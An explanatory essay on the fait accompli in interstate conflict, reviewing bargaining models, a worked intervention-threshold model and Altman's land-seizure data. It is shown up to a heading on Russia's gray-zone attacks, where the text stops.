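# Faits accomplis and limited aims: taking gains without drawing outsiders into a conflict

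## What a fait accompli is, and why the outsider matters

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one party takes without consent, expecting others to accept it and not escalate. Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014 is a recent example. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, the political scientist Altman (2018) describes three options Russia had. It could have defeated the Ukrainian army and dictated terms, or demanded the peninsula and threatened to attack if Ukraine refused. It chose the third option, which was to take Crimea and bet that neither Ukraine nor NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, would attack to recover it.

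The *challenger* in such a case is the party that moves to change the existing situation in its favor, here Russia. The *target* is the party at whose expense the challenger gains, here Ukraine. An *outsider* is a third party that could enter the dispute against the challenger; in 2014 that meant the NATO countries, above all the United States. *Intervention* means an outsider's use of force to stop or reverse the gain. Sanctions and arms deliveries are lesser measures that a challenger may be quite willing to accept, so the term does not cover them.

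### Brute force, coercion and the fait accompli

Altman explains the three options with a robbery. An armed criminal meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can make the man hand it over by threatening to shoot, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

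The robber may get the wallet in all three versions, but each depends on something different. Brute force works if he can disable the victim. Coercion works if the victim believes the threat and hands the wallet over. After a grab, the victim is unhurt and free to fight, so the robber is counting on him to decide that a wallet is not worth a fight with an armed man. Unlike a challenger who uses brute force to win a war, one who makes a grab is trying to avoid war. Such a challenger needs no believable threat to make the gain, although Altman adds that credibility helps in keeping it afterward. But the gain must be modest, because a robber who tried to grab everything the victim owned would leave him little reason to hold back. *Limited aims* are goals that a challenger deliberately sets below what it could take if the target were its only opponent.

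*Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson 2016) uses a broader category than Altman's, sorting faits accomplis into gradual or decisive and coercive or non-coercive. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956 was decisive and, in Jackson's view, non-coercive. North Korea's small, recurring acts of violence against the US-South Korean alliance are gradual, and they weaken the alliance's threat to retaliate. Altman's category makes cases easier to count, but Jackson's usefully covers challengers that take something first and then use threats to keep it.

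Altman's categories describe a relation between two parties, so one act can fall under two of them. If the robber shoots his victim in a busy street, he uses brute force against the victim but presents the passers-by with a fait accompli, because he has done nothing to disable them and is betting that they will let him go. Altman classifies Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as brute force, which is right with respect to Kuwait. But the invasion was a fait accompli toward the United States, which Iraq had no means of disabling.

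When a strong state moves against a weak neighbor, this second relation often decides whether the gain lasts. The National Interest's *South China Sea* (2019) describes the fait accompli as a move aimed at both the victim, which could fight back and make the war long, and possible interveners, which could make it wider. Brute force and coercion usually take long enough for outsiders to step in while there is still something to defend. After a quick seizure, an outsider can only push the challenger out, which is a heavy burden and usually requires it to start shooting. The political scientist Oran Young, whom Jackson quotes, called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

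### How an outsider shifts the bargain

Political scientists usually start from the cost of war to explain why a loser might let a gain stand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two parties who have to divide $100. They can instead fight a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). Both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30, and these splits make up the *bargaining range*.

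Let *p* be the challenger's chance of winning a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to the challenger and the target, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side seeks or avoids risk for its own sake, a settlement acceptable to both gives the challenger a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This range widens as the costs of war rise, and it shifts up or down with *p*.

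The same arithmetic shows roughly how much a challenger can take without asking. If it seizes $60 of the $100, the target still has $40, which is more than the $30 it expects from a war, so it has reason not to fight. If the challenger seizes $75, the target does better by fighting. Now add an outsider that is certain to join the target, and suppose (these numbers are not Fearon's) that its help cuts the challenger's chance of victory from 50 percent to 30 percent while the costs stay the same. War is now worth $50 to the target and $10 to the challenger. The range for the challenger's share falls from $30–$70 to $10–$50, so seizing $60, which was safe before, now leads to war.

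That slide happens only if the target expects the outsider to intervene. A challenger that can keep the outsider out restores the first range, which in this example is worth up to $20 to the challenger. Whether the outsider intervenes may depend on how much the challenger takes. The *intervention threshold* is the smallest gain that an outsider would fight to stop or reverse rather than accept. If the challenger takes less than that, it faces only the target.

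A challenger can still make some gains when an outsider protects the target. In the example, a target with an ally certain to intervene would still let $40 go, since the $60 it keeps is worth more than a war. Yuen (2009), in *Target Concessions in the Shadow of Intervention*, concludes more formally that targets still make concessions when intervention is certain. *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014) uses a three-player model to show that a target's alliances affect both the challenger's demand and the target's behavior. On this account, an alliance can have some of its effect before any crisis is visible, by making the challenger demand less.

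Given Fearon's assumptions, his range always exists between two parties, but Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that it may not exist among three. Each party then has a second opponent it could attack, and their preferences can lie so far apart that no settlement satisfies all of them, even when everyone knows everyone else's strength and can rely on agreements. This result applies to disputes over a policy, where a single outcome affects everybody. If the three are dividing up a good, there is a settlement they all prefer to war.

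A challenger and its target can mostly divide land between them, but an outsider seldom wants a share of it. According to The National Interest, outsiders have reason to care because the challenger may go further and because an unanswered seizure may embolden other states. Those concerns look more like Gallop's policy disputes than disputes over dividing land, so there may not always be a settlement that satisfies all three.

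Gallop also reports that militarized disputes with more than two parties have escalated to war about 15 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for disputes between two. Serious disputes probably draw in more participants, so the gap doesn't show that additional parties cause wars.

Even when acceptable settlements exist, a challenger may seize something before asking for it because a demand would warn the target. The target could then reinforce the place in question, and friendly states could send troops. Jackson summarizes an argument by Ahmer Tarar that treats this as a commitment problem: the challenger moves first because it does not believe the target will hold off from preparations that would block a seizure or make it harder. Moving first may also improve the challenger's odds in any war that follows, because its troops are already in position.

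### What a challenger can adjust

A challenger that wants to keep outsiders out has four things to work with.

- **Size:** a smaller gain gives an outsider less reason to fight over it.
- **Speed:** a fast move can be finished within the outsider's *decision time*, which is the time it needs to notice a move, attribute it, agree on a response and act.
- **Ambiguity:** doubt about who acted, or about whether the act counts as an attack, makes it harder for an outsider to justify force and for allies to agree on it.
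- **Cost of entry:** a challenger can raise the price of intervention with forces that would meet an arriving army, or with threats, including nuclear ones.

Defenders can make it much harder to take even a small gain without involving an outsider by using a *tripwire*, a small outside force placed so that an attack on the target also hits the outsider. Altman gives West Berlin as the precedent. The Western garrison there during the Cold War could not have held the city against a Soviet attack, but the Soviet Union would have had to fight American, British and French soldiers to take it.

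There is some evidence that challengers look for ambiguity. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states exploit weaknesses in the limits their adversaries set. He found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning either an island lying awkwardly between two countries' core territories or a stretch of unclear border. The similar phrase *gray zone* is broader and covers hostile action that a state keeps short of open war.

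The visibility of a move can also matter. Argentina occupied Southern Thule, a remote British island in the South Atlantic, in 1976, and the British government kept the news from parliament and the public for eighteen months. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands openly in 1982, and Britain sent a fleet. The National Interest attributes the difference to publicity, arguing that British policymakers placed little value on either territory. Publicity probably explains part of the difference. But the Falklands also had a settled population that considered itself British, while Southern Thule was uninhabited, so comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of publicity.

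### The idea in earlier writing on deterrence

Much of this is decades old, although Jackson found that the classic works on coercion mention the fait accompli mostly in passing. The best-known remarks are by the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he describes a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and there is never an obvious moment to punish him. *Salami tactics* are repeated small faits accomplis of this kind, each below the intervention threshold. They can defeat a promise that would have held against an open invasion, because no single gain is worth a war and each one that goes unanswered makes the commitment, in Schelling's words, "appear porous and infirm".

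*Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), by Alexander George and Richard Smoke, places the fait accompli in a broader account of how deterrence fails. Its main point is that deterrence can fail by degrees. A defender may deter an all-out attack and still lose something to a challenger who finds an option that the defender's threats do not cover well. This partial failure is easy to miss if one asks only whether a major war broke out. The patterns the book describes include the quick fait accompli, the limited probe (which the challenger can call off if it meets resistance), and slower forms of controlled pressure.

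In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), John Mearsheimer examined a military strategy in which an attacker uses surprise to seize territory before the defender can mobilize, then goes over to the defensive so that the victim bears the burden of attacking. He doubted that such attacks would stay limited, because the victim may refuse to accept the loss and draw the attacker into the long war of attrition it had hoped to avoid. One of his cases was Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in October 1973, which was meant to take and hold a strip of land on the far bank. Within about ten days, Israeli forces had crossed the canal in the other direction.

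Altman replies that most land seizures do not start wars. Among 36 seizures of islands since 1918, he finds that only the Falklands seizure provoked a war. Islands are a favorable case for his argument because they are often small and far from anything vital. Challengers also choose places where they expect to succeed, so the record is weaker evidence about the large attacks on prepared armies that worried Mearsheimer.

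Altman does not treat the strategy as safe, either. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, he shows that miscalculated faits accomplis have sparked many of the wars since 1945. This is consistent with his reply to Mearsheimer, because if seizures are common enough, even a low failure rate can produce many wars. In his 2018 slides, Altman judged that a miscalculated fait accompli by Russia or China was probably the most likely path to war between the United States and either country.

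## How a challenger works out what it can take: a worked model

A miscalculated seizure can start the war that the challenger hoped to avoid, so the challenger needs to estimate the intervention threshold before it moves. A small model illustrates what goes into that estimate. Its numbers are made up, and it does not come from the literature, although several published models share parts of it.

### The basic calculation

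Suppose that a challenger wants a territory whose owner is too weak to stop it, and that only one outsider could. The challenger can take any share *x* of the territory, from nothing (0) to all of it (1). Let *v* be what it is worth to the outsider to keep the whole territory out of the challenger's hands, *q* the chance that an intervention would succeed, and *c* the cost of intervening, whether or not it succeeds. On average, fighting over a share *x* saves the outsider *qvx* and costs it *c*. It therefore fights if *qvx* is larger than *c*, which puts the threshold at

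*x*\* = *c* / (*qv*).

With *v* = 100, *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 12, the threshold is 12/60, or 0.20. If the challenger takes a tenth of the territory, intervention is worth 6 to the outsider and costs 12, so the outsider stays out. If the challenger takes half, intervention is worth 30, and the outsider fights. At exactly 0.20 the benefit equals the cost, and the outsider stays out by assumption.

The challenger has to compare a safe 0.20 of the territory with what it could expect from trying to take all of it. If it tried, the outsider would enter, and the challenger would keep the territory only 40 percent of the time. If its losses in the war were also worth 0.30 of the territory, its expected return would be 0.40 − 0.30, or 0.10, half of what it could take safely.

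Any share in between does worse than both the safe fifth and the gamble. If the challenger takes half, the outsider still enters and the war still does 0.30 of damage to the challenger, which has only a 40 percent chance of keeping that half, so it should expect to lose 0.10. A challenger that thinks the outsider will fight anyway therefore has a reason to take everything. Limited aims also depend on how badly the outsider can hurt the challenger. If the war did only 0.15 of damage, trying for everything would return 0.25, more than the challenger would get by stopping at a fifth.

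### What moves the threshold

Each of the following changes starts again from the base case.

| Situation | Cost of intervening ÷ value of saving the whole | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12 ÷ 60 | 0.20 |
| The seizure is already complete | 18 ÷ 30 | 0.60 |
| The outsider is only 60% sure it is an attack | 16 ÷ 36 | 0.44 |
| Intervention carries a 2% risk of a nuclear loss | 24 ÷ 60 | 0.40 |

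Completion has the largest effect. Once the challenger's troops have dug in, the outsider has to attack them. Suppose this lowers its chance of success to 0.3 and raises its cost to 18. The threshold then triples. The lower chance of success alone would raise it to 0.40, and the higher cost alone to 0.30.

Ambiguity lowers the outsider's expected gain from intervening and raises its expected cost. If the outsider is only 60 percent sure that it is seeing an attack rather than, say, a local revolt, the expected value of saving the whole territory drops from 60 to 36. Suppose that intervening by mistake would add 10 to the cost. A 40 percent chance of that mistake adds 4, bringing the expected cost to 16 and the threshold to 16/36, or about 0.44. This doubt usually fades as evidence comes in, but the challenger may need it to last only until the seizure is complete. After that, the outsider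 can be quite certain about what happened and still face a threshold of 0.60.

In the nuclear case, even a small probability has a large effect because the loss is so large. A 2 percent risk of losing 600 adds 12 to the expected loss from intervening and doubles the threshold. At 1 percent, the threshold would be 0.30. The threshold depends on the probability the outsider believes, so a challenger can raise the threshold with a threat it never intends to carry out, if the outsider takes the threat seriously.

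Together, these two changes let the challenger keep the whole territory, which neither would allow by itself. If the challenger completes the seizure and then adds the nuclear risk, the outsider would lose 30 (18 + 12) by intervening and gain at most 30, so the threshold rises to 1.00.

Speed limits how much a challenger can take. Suppose that taking the whole territory needs 20 days, that smaller seizures take proportionally less time, and that the outsider decides in 5 days. The challenger can then finish any seizure smaller than 0.25 of the territory before the outsider can act. A larger seizure would still be under way, when the threshold for intervention is 0.20, so the outsider would intervene. The challenger can therefore take just under 0.25. It could keep 0.60 if it had time to finish, but for that the outsider would have to take 12 days to decide. A much faster challenger, as one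 relying on AI agents might be, could take 0.60 even if the outsider still decided in 5 days.

An outsider can have reasons to fight that do not depend on the size of the gain, and these lower the threshold. Suppose the outsider would also lose 10 in reputation with its other allies if it failed to reverse any seizure. The threshold then falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If it would lose 20, it would be willing to fight over even the smallest gain.

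The military balance may matter less than expected. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, argued that new forces to blunt such an attack would have at best a marginal effect on an adversary's calculation. The worked model supports this for small gains. Even if the outsider were certain to win, the threshold would fall only to 12/100, so a challenger that took just a tenth of the territory would still be safe. The balance matters a great deal for a large seizure, because it helps determine whether the outsider can still undo the gain with losses it would accept.

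### Taking a little at a time

A challenger that can safely take only a fifth may hope to come back for the rest. In the base case, reversing a slice of 0.15 is worth 9 to the outsider, less than the 12 that intervention costs, so the outsider does not intervene. If it judged every later slice the same way, the challenger would take the whole territory in seven steps without ever giving the outsider a good enough reason to fight.

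The outsider can do better by considering the slices together. After two of them the challenger holds 0.30, and trying to recover both is worth 18, which is more than the cost of intervening. But this holds only while the earlier slice is still easy to recover. If the challenger has dug in on both, so that the outsider's chance of success is 0.3 and its cost is 18, trying to recover them is worth only 9. The challenger could then take four slices, or 0.60, before the outsider had a reason to intervene. Pausing between slices may therefore be part of the method, since it gives the challenger time to consolidate.

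An outsider can also take possible later losses into account. Suppose that accepting a slice of 0.15 brings a 50 percent chance of losing another 0.40, and that a successful intervention now would prevent both losses. Intervention then protects 0.35 on average, which is worth 21, so the outsider fights over a slice it would otherwise have ignored. It would fight at any chance above 12.5 percent, because the value of fighting would then exceed 12.

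However, a state may accept a series of small losses even when it foresees that they will weaken it. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide a territory over many rounds. In each round one state presents a new division as a fait accompli, and the other either accepts it or fights a war that eliminates one of them. The odds in that war depend on what each held in the previous round, so giving up land makes a state weaker in the next confrontation. Both states understand this from the start. They still avoid war as long as small transfers of land change the odds only slightly, because the challenger can always find a division that the other state is just willing to accept.

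A simple case of Fearon's equation shows how small such slices can be. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, that the target values each round at 90 percent of the round before, and that fighting a war would do it harm equal to the value of holding all the land for two rounds. Each slice is then 2 percent of all the land. A target that began with half the land would lose it all after 25 rounds without ever having a reason to fight. If it valued each round at 95 percent of the one before, each slice would shrink to 0.5 percent and losing everything would take 100 rounds. A target that cares more about the future gives up less at a time, but in this case it still loses everything.

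How much the target loses in each version of the game depends on how much extra land adds to military strength. If it adds little, the two states settle at a stable division from almost any starting point. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out weaker can lose nearly all of its territory.

Fearon also shows where small steps fail. If a mountain range or a river separates the two states, a foothold on the far side may give the challenger a sudden jump in military advantage. The target may then fight over that foothold, because the challenger cannot commit to not using its new strength to demand more. Similarly, if land can be divided only into large pieces, a target that cares enough about the future may prefer war to giving up even the smallest piece, and the challenger must then either stop or fight. Fearon's game has no outsider, but the argument also applies to outsiders. An outsider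 should worry most about losses of territory that would make later help much harder, such as the port or airfield where its own troops would land.

The two states in Fearon's game agree about what the future holds. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, drops that assumption and lets a challenger expect more future gains than its rival fears. The rival decides whether to accept a completed fait accompli or retaliate, and retaliation may mean war or lesser measures such as sanctions. In the letters used above, the rival accepts when

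*c* > *q*(*i* + *f*),

where *i* is what it has just lost and *f* is what it expects to lose later if it does nothing. In the earlier example *i* is 15 and *f* is 20, so the right-hand side is 21 and a rival with a cost of 12 retaliates.

From this game Maass derives five conditions under which salami tactics appeal most to a challenger:

- Retaliation would be costly for the rival.
- The rival would be unlikely to reverse the gain.
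- The fait accompli costs the challenger little.
- The rival has little fear of further losses.
- The challenger expects further gains.

The conditions come from two requirements. A gain must be small enough for the rival to accept and large enough to cover the challenger's own costs. If the move costs the challenger 4 and neither side expects later gains or losses, any gain between 4 and 20 meets both requirements. If the rival expects to lose another 10 later, the upper limit falls to 10, and if it expects to lose 16 or more, no gain is both safe and worth making. A challenger that expects later gains can begin with a gain smaller than its cost. The challenger therefore does best when it plans to take more and the rival does not expect it to.

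The United States' annexation of Florida shows how a challenger can hide such plans. Spain held Florida, and agents of President James Madison encouraged rebellions there. The United States annexed the areas around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to fight the Seminole, also seized all but one of the remaining Spanish forts. Each time, American leaders blamed private adventurers or an overzealous general, and they offered Spain a firm boundary farther west as reassurance. Spain ceded Florida by treaty in 1819. John Quincy Adams had negotiated that treaty as secretary of state, and six years later he told his envoy in Mexico to raise the idea of moving the boundary.

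The outsiders in this case were the other European powers. Spain had hoped for their help, but at their conference at Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818, Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, secured an agreement to refuse Spain military aid. According to Maass, Britain cared more about trade concessions than about saving the Spanish empire. In the worked model, this is a low *v*. With *v* at 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold would be 2.00, and the outsider would stay out even if the challenger took everything.

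Maass's game has only two players, so it leaves out Britain. In the Florida case, the rival is Spain, the target. When Maass applies the same game to Russia and Ukraine, the rival is the United States, an outsider, so Ukraine, the target, has no move. He chose both cases because they fit the model's assumptions, so they can show how the five conditions work but not how often states behave this way.

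In the game, a challenger may also go ahead when it expects retaliation, provided that the retaliation is unlikely to undo the gain. This separates sanctions from intervention. Suppose that the rival loses 3 by imposing sanctions, which have a 10 percent chance of reversing a gain worth 15 now and 20 later. The rival imposes them because their expected benefit is 10 percent of 35, or 3.5. The challenger loses 5 by making the move and 20 from the sanctions, but it expects to keep 90 percent of 35, or 31.5, for a net gain of 6.5. Maass uses this result to explain why Russia annexed Crimea although it probably expected sanctions.

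### Which published models include an outsider

Gallop notes that most theories of conflict between states have two actors, and the same is true of much of the formal work on seizures. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), which Maass treats as the most prominent model, has a challenger and a target. Tarar gives two reasons why a challenger might seize something instead of bargaining for it. First, when the challenger is unsure how willing the target is to fight, a limited seizure can be better than a war or an ultimatum. Second, under the commitment problem described earlier, the challenger expects the target to use any delay to prepare. Maass objects that Tarar's target can only accept the seizure or fight, and cannot punish the challenger in a lesser way, and that the model leaves out the prospect of repeated seizures.

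In *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, Hastey (2020) studies a rising state and a declining one, and finds that any shift in power can trigger a fait accompli if the rising state can change the situation easily enough. This departs from the usual view in power transition theory that a rising state waits until it has nearly caught up before it challenges. Hastey also finds that preventive war, in which the declining state attacks while it still has the advantage, can occur under weaker conditions than earlier models required. Both findings suggest that a challenger should consider how the threshold will change. If the outsider is losing relative power, *q* will fall, and a share that is dangerous to take this year may be safe in a few years.

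Suzanne Werner's *Deterring Intervention* (2000) is the published argument closest to the worked model. Werner assumes the attacker chooses the stakes of a war. An attacker that fears a third party can lower its demands until the third party no longer has enough reason to join. The third party may then appear uninterested in the dispute, even though the attacker asked for less because it feared intervention. This makes it hard to judge an outsider's influence by counting the wars it enters.

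Yuen finds that targets still concede when intervention is certain, which counts against the common worry that alliances create moral hazard, meaning that a target with outside support will take risks it would otherwise avoid. If the challenger asks for less because of the outsider, outside support can make concessions more likely but smaller.

*To Concede or to Resist?*, by Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, presents a three-player model in which the target's ally can recommend a settlement as well as fight. A target that values the alliance highly may then concede without further escalation. The paper also reports statistical evidence for this. A challenger with limited aims might therefore hope that, if its demand is small enough, the outsider will press the target to accept it rather than just stay neutral.

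In all of these accounts the outsider mainly decides whether to fight or how to influence a settlement. Grillo and Nicolo, economists at the University of Padua, give their third country more options. It can impose public sanctions, send military aid that the attacker does not observe, and deter the attacker through a military pact. The third country is uncertain how strong the attacker is. The outcome of the dispute provides evidence of that strength and also affects how aggressive the attacker will be later. Hidden aid is a particular problem for a challenger, which may calculate the outsider's threshold correctly and still find the target harder to defeat than it expected.

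### When the challenger does not know the threshold

The worked model has so far assumed that the challenger knows *v*, *q* and *c*. In practice, it has to guess how the outsider sees all three. Maass acknowledges a similar problem in his model, where the challenger's leaders estimate every quantity. If the rival values the stakes differently, its reaction may surprise them.

If the challenger knows everything except the outsider's cost of intervening, and that cost is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 18, the threshold is between 0.10 and 0.30. Taking the average, which is still 0.20, would be a mistake because the challenger's overall expected return would be slightly below zero. It would have an even chance of gaining 0.20 or facing a war with an expected return of 0.08 − 0.30, or −0.22. The best limited move is now to take 0.10, which is safe in every case.

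But the challenger can also expect 0.10 if it tries for everything, since the outsider would fight over the whole territory in any case. In the base case, limited aims were worth twice as much as that gamble, and uncertainty has removed the advantage. So doubt about the threshold does not always make a challenger more careful. It reduces the value of a limited seizure without changing the value of an unlimited one, and if war were slightly less damaging to the challenger, the challenger would now do better to try for everything.

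Greater uncertainty makes some risk worth taking. If the cost of intervening could be anything from 6 to 36, the threshold lies between 0.10 and 0.60. The challenger then does best by taking about 0.22, which carries a 23 percent chance of war and an expected return of about 0.12. Using a more general model, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) find in *Causes of War* that the best bargaining strategy may involve a calculated risk of war, for example by creating a fait accompli. They also find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power. Some wars that follow a seizure may therefore result from a gamble that was reasonable when the challenger made it.

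This makes it hard to say whether outsiders should announce their thresholds. A challenger that knew the threshold was 0.20 would take exactly that much, while one that placed it between 0.10 and 0.30 might take only half as much. With the wider range, however, the challenger takes slightly more than if it knew the threshold was 0.20, and war follows nearly a quarter of the time. Vagueness can protect a little more territory, but it also leads to some wars that a clear statement would have prevented.

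A challenger may also tend to overestimate what it can take. Maass lists several biases that lead governments to overestimate a rival's ambitions, including a tendency to blame unwelcome acts on hostile intent rather than circumstances. Leaders may also be slow to accept a recent loss, which makes them more willing to fight to reverse it. If so, the actual threshold is lower than a calculation of costs and benefits would suggest, at least just after a seizure. This gives the challenger another reason to consolidate quickly.

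A challenger can try to find the threshold by testing it. It can make a small intrusion that it can disown, such as sending a patrol across a line "by mistake", and learn something about how the outsider will react. Maass points out that even a failed attempt can provide useful intelligence. But the outsider learns from the test too. In the earlier example, a slice of 0.15 was safe until the outsider put the chance of losing another 0.40 at 12.5 percent, and a series of probes could easily persuade it that the chance is higher.

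## What the record of land seizures shows

In the worked model, a challenger stops at a small gain because an outsider would fight over a larger one. Historically, states that seized land have mostly taken small pieces, and outsiders have rarely fought to get them back. It is harder to establish whether states take small pieces because outsiders rarely fight over them.

### Counting seizures

The main data come from Altman, who compiled a list of land seizures since 1918. He codes each gain by what the challenger tried to take and how. An attempt to conquer an entire state counts as brute force, and an attempt to conquer a small part of one counts as a land grab, which is his measure of the fait accompli. A third category covers territory that a state handed over under threat. This coding is practical because researchers can usually find out how much land a challenger went after but often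 can't find out how it expected other states to react. But it relies on the assumption that challengers who attempted land grabs wanted to avoid war, so the data cannot confirm this.

The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports the totals that Altman published in *International Studies Quarterly*. From 1918 to 2016, challengers seized territory in 112 land grabs, while only 13 publicly declared threats led a state to give up territory. The 112 include 28 cases in which the target immediately tried to retake the land, which Altman counts as separate land grabs. Excluding those cases leaves 84, still more than six for every successful threat.

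These totals don't measure how often each method works. They leave out failed threats and threats made in private. They also count land that challengers took but didn't keep, such as the Falklands, which Argentina seized and Britain recovered ten weeks later.

Altman also gives totals for the years since 1945, and subtraction supplies the earlier period.

| Period | Land grabs | Land grabs per year | Coerced cessions |
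|---|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 1.1 | 2 |

The yearly rate of faits accomplis has hardly changed, although The National Interest describes them as on the rise. Since there are many more states than in 1918, the rate per state has probably fallen. Transfers of territory under threat have declined much more, from about one every two and a half years to about one every 36 years since 1945. Faits accomplis are now the main way states take territory, largely because the alternatives have become rare.

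### From large conquests to small ones

Earlier researchers had concluded that conquest was dying out. They credited a *territorial integrity norm*, a shared rule that states should not change borders by force, with sharply reducing conquest after 1945 and nearly ending it after 1975. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) uses fuller data and finds this decline only in attempts to conquer entire states. Attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common than the earlier researchers had recognized.

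Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. They now more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They have also increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a war.

Altman uses these patterns to argue that the norm against taking territory does not explain why conquest has shrunk. Such a norm should have reduced small seizures as well as large ones, but seizures of small, thinly populated and undefended places have not declined. He concludes that the danger of war restrains challengers, and that conquest has shrunk because war has declined, rather than the other way round.

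This fits the idea that challengers limit their aims to keep outsiders out, but it fits other explanations equally well, because the data do not show whose reaction the challenger feared. An empty island without a garrison appeals to a challenger that worries only about the target, since nobody there can resist and the owner loses little. A challenger that worries about the target's allies might choose the same island because they would find it hard to justify a war over it. Separating these explanations would require comparing targets that can defend themselves equally well but have different amounts of outside support.

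O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, offers another explanation, the illegitimacy of war itself. He agrees that the territorial integrity norm does not account for the changes, and he uses his explanation to cover a wider set of them. Declarations of war, peace treaties and changes to state boundaries have all declined or disappeared along with conquest, while the wars that still occur are increasingly faits accomplis whose results other states often refuse to recognize as legal. If he is right, a challenger might keep a seizure small and quick so that it doesn't look like a war, even when no outsider would have fought. The two explanations overlap, though, because the decision to recognize or punish a gain rests largely with outsiders.

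War on the Rocks objects that most of Altman's cases involve small islands, rugged and sparsely populated land, or covert infiltration. Crimea, with about two million people, is unusual among them. The record is therefore a good guide to what happens when a state takes a reef or a mountain ridge, but a much poorer one to what would happen if it took a city.

### What happens after a seizure

Island seizures are the clearest cases. Altman counts 36, though only 28 are unique cases, and finds that only the Falklands seizure led to war. He also notes that in the past century no third party has fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure.

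Twenty-eight cases are too few to show that intervention never happens. If outsiders had a 5 percent chance of intervening in each case, and the cases were independent, there would be a 24 percent chance of no intervention in all 28. If the chance of intervention were 10 percent in each case, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5 percent. A challenger planning to take an island could reasonably conclude that the usual risk is low, but a one-in-ten risk of war with a great power could still deter it.

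Small seizures can also become very dangerous. In 2018 Altman counted two occasions when nuclear powers had fought each other, and cited both as reasons to study the fait accompli. China and the Soviet Union clashed in 1969 over Zhenbao, an island in a border river, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999 over mountain positions near Kargil, in Kashmir.

Targets try to reverse the loss at once in about two-thirds of faits accomplis and hold back in the other third. That share of immediate attempts is well above the 28 in Altman's 84 episodes, probably because the two figures are based on different definitions of a seizure and a response. Targets tend to hold back when the lost territory is not vital and restraint serves a larger purpose, such as getting a better overall settlement or being free to deal with a more pressing threat.

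Most attempts to reverse a fait accompli succeed. This is surprising because, in the worked model, completing a seizure halved the outsider's chance of undoing it and increased the losses it would suffer by trying. Real challengers are often less committed than the model assumes. They expected an easy gain, and they tend to give it up when they discover that they underestimated the target's resolve and overestimated international support for their own cause. But targets presumably fight back mostly where they expect to win, so a challenger that has consolidated its hold may never face an attempt. The high success rate is therefore compatible with the model's assumption that consolidation makes a seizure harder to reverse.

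A challenger can misjudge outsiders by misjudging how much international support it will get. Even if it is right that nobody will send troops, it can still lose if it was counting on sympathetic outsiders to press the target to settle.

### Officers, prestige and domestic politics

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center, he finds that the motives are often about image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the analysis above, that the challenger is a government that wants land and considers how much it can safely take.

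States seize, and even fight wars over, remarkably small areas. The usual explanations are that the land has material value or that members of the challenger's main ethnic group live there, but in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that these largely fail to explain which disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that the people responsible more often want others to see them take the land. An officer who plants a flag on a disputed hill may win a promotion or political office, especially in a state where the military has a lot of political power.

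If this is right, many seizures are small for reasons unrelated to outsiders. A local commander has limited troops and can make a reputation by taking one hill. In the worked model, the value of a seizure to the challenger grew with its size, so the challenger took everything up to the threshold. If most of the reward comes from the act itself, the challenger may stop far below the threshold. For example, if an outsider would tolerate the loss of 0.20 of a territory, a government held back only by that outsider would take all 0.20, while an officer seeking a promotion might stop at 0.02.

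The two explanations also imply different approaches to publicity. A challenger worried about outsiders often benefits from keeping a seizure quiet or leaving it unclear who carried it out, but an officer who wants credit needs people, at least at home, to know who was responsible.

Both can still be true of the same seizure if an officer starts it and the government then decides whether to keep the land. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson studies territory that a state's agents on its periphery acquired without a plan from the capital. Leaders are more likely to accept such a gain when they think keeping it carries little geopolitical risk. General Jackson's seizure of the Spanish forts in Florida, described earlier, partly fits this pattern. In such cases the intervention threshold matters after the seizure, when the leader keeps what other powers will tolerate and disowns or returns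 the rest. A historian who looked only at the gains that lasted would therefore think they had been chosen carefully, even if nobody had weighed the risks beforehand.

### Russia's gray-zone attacks

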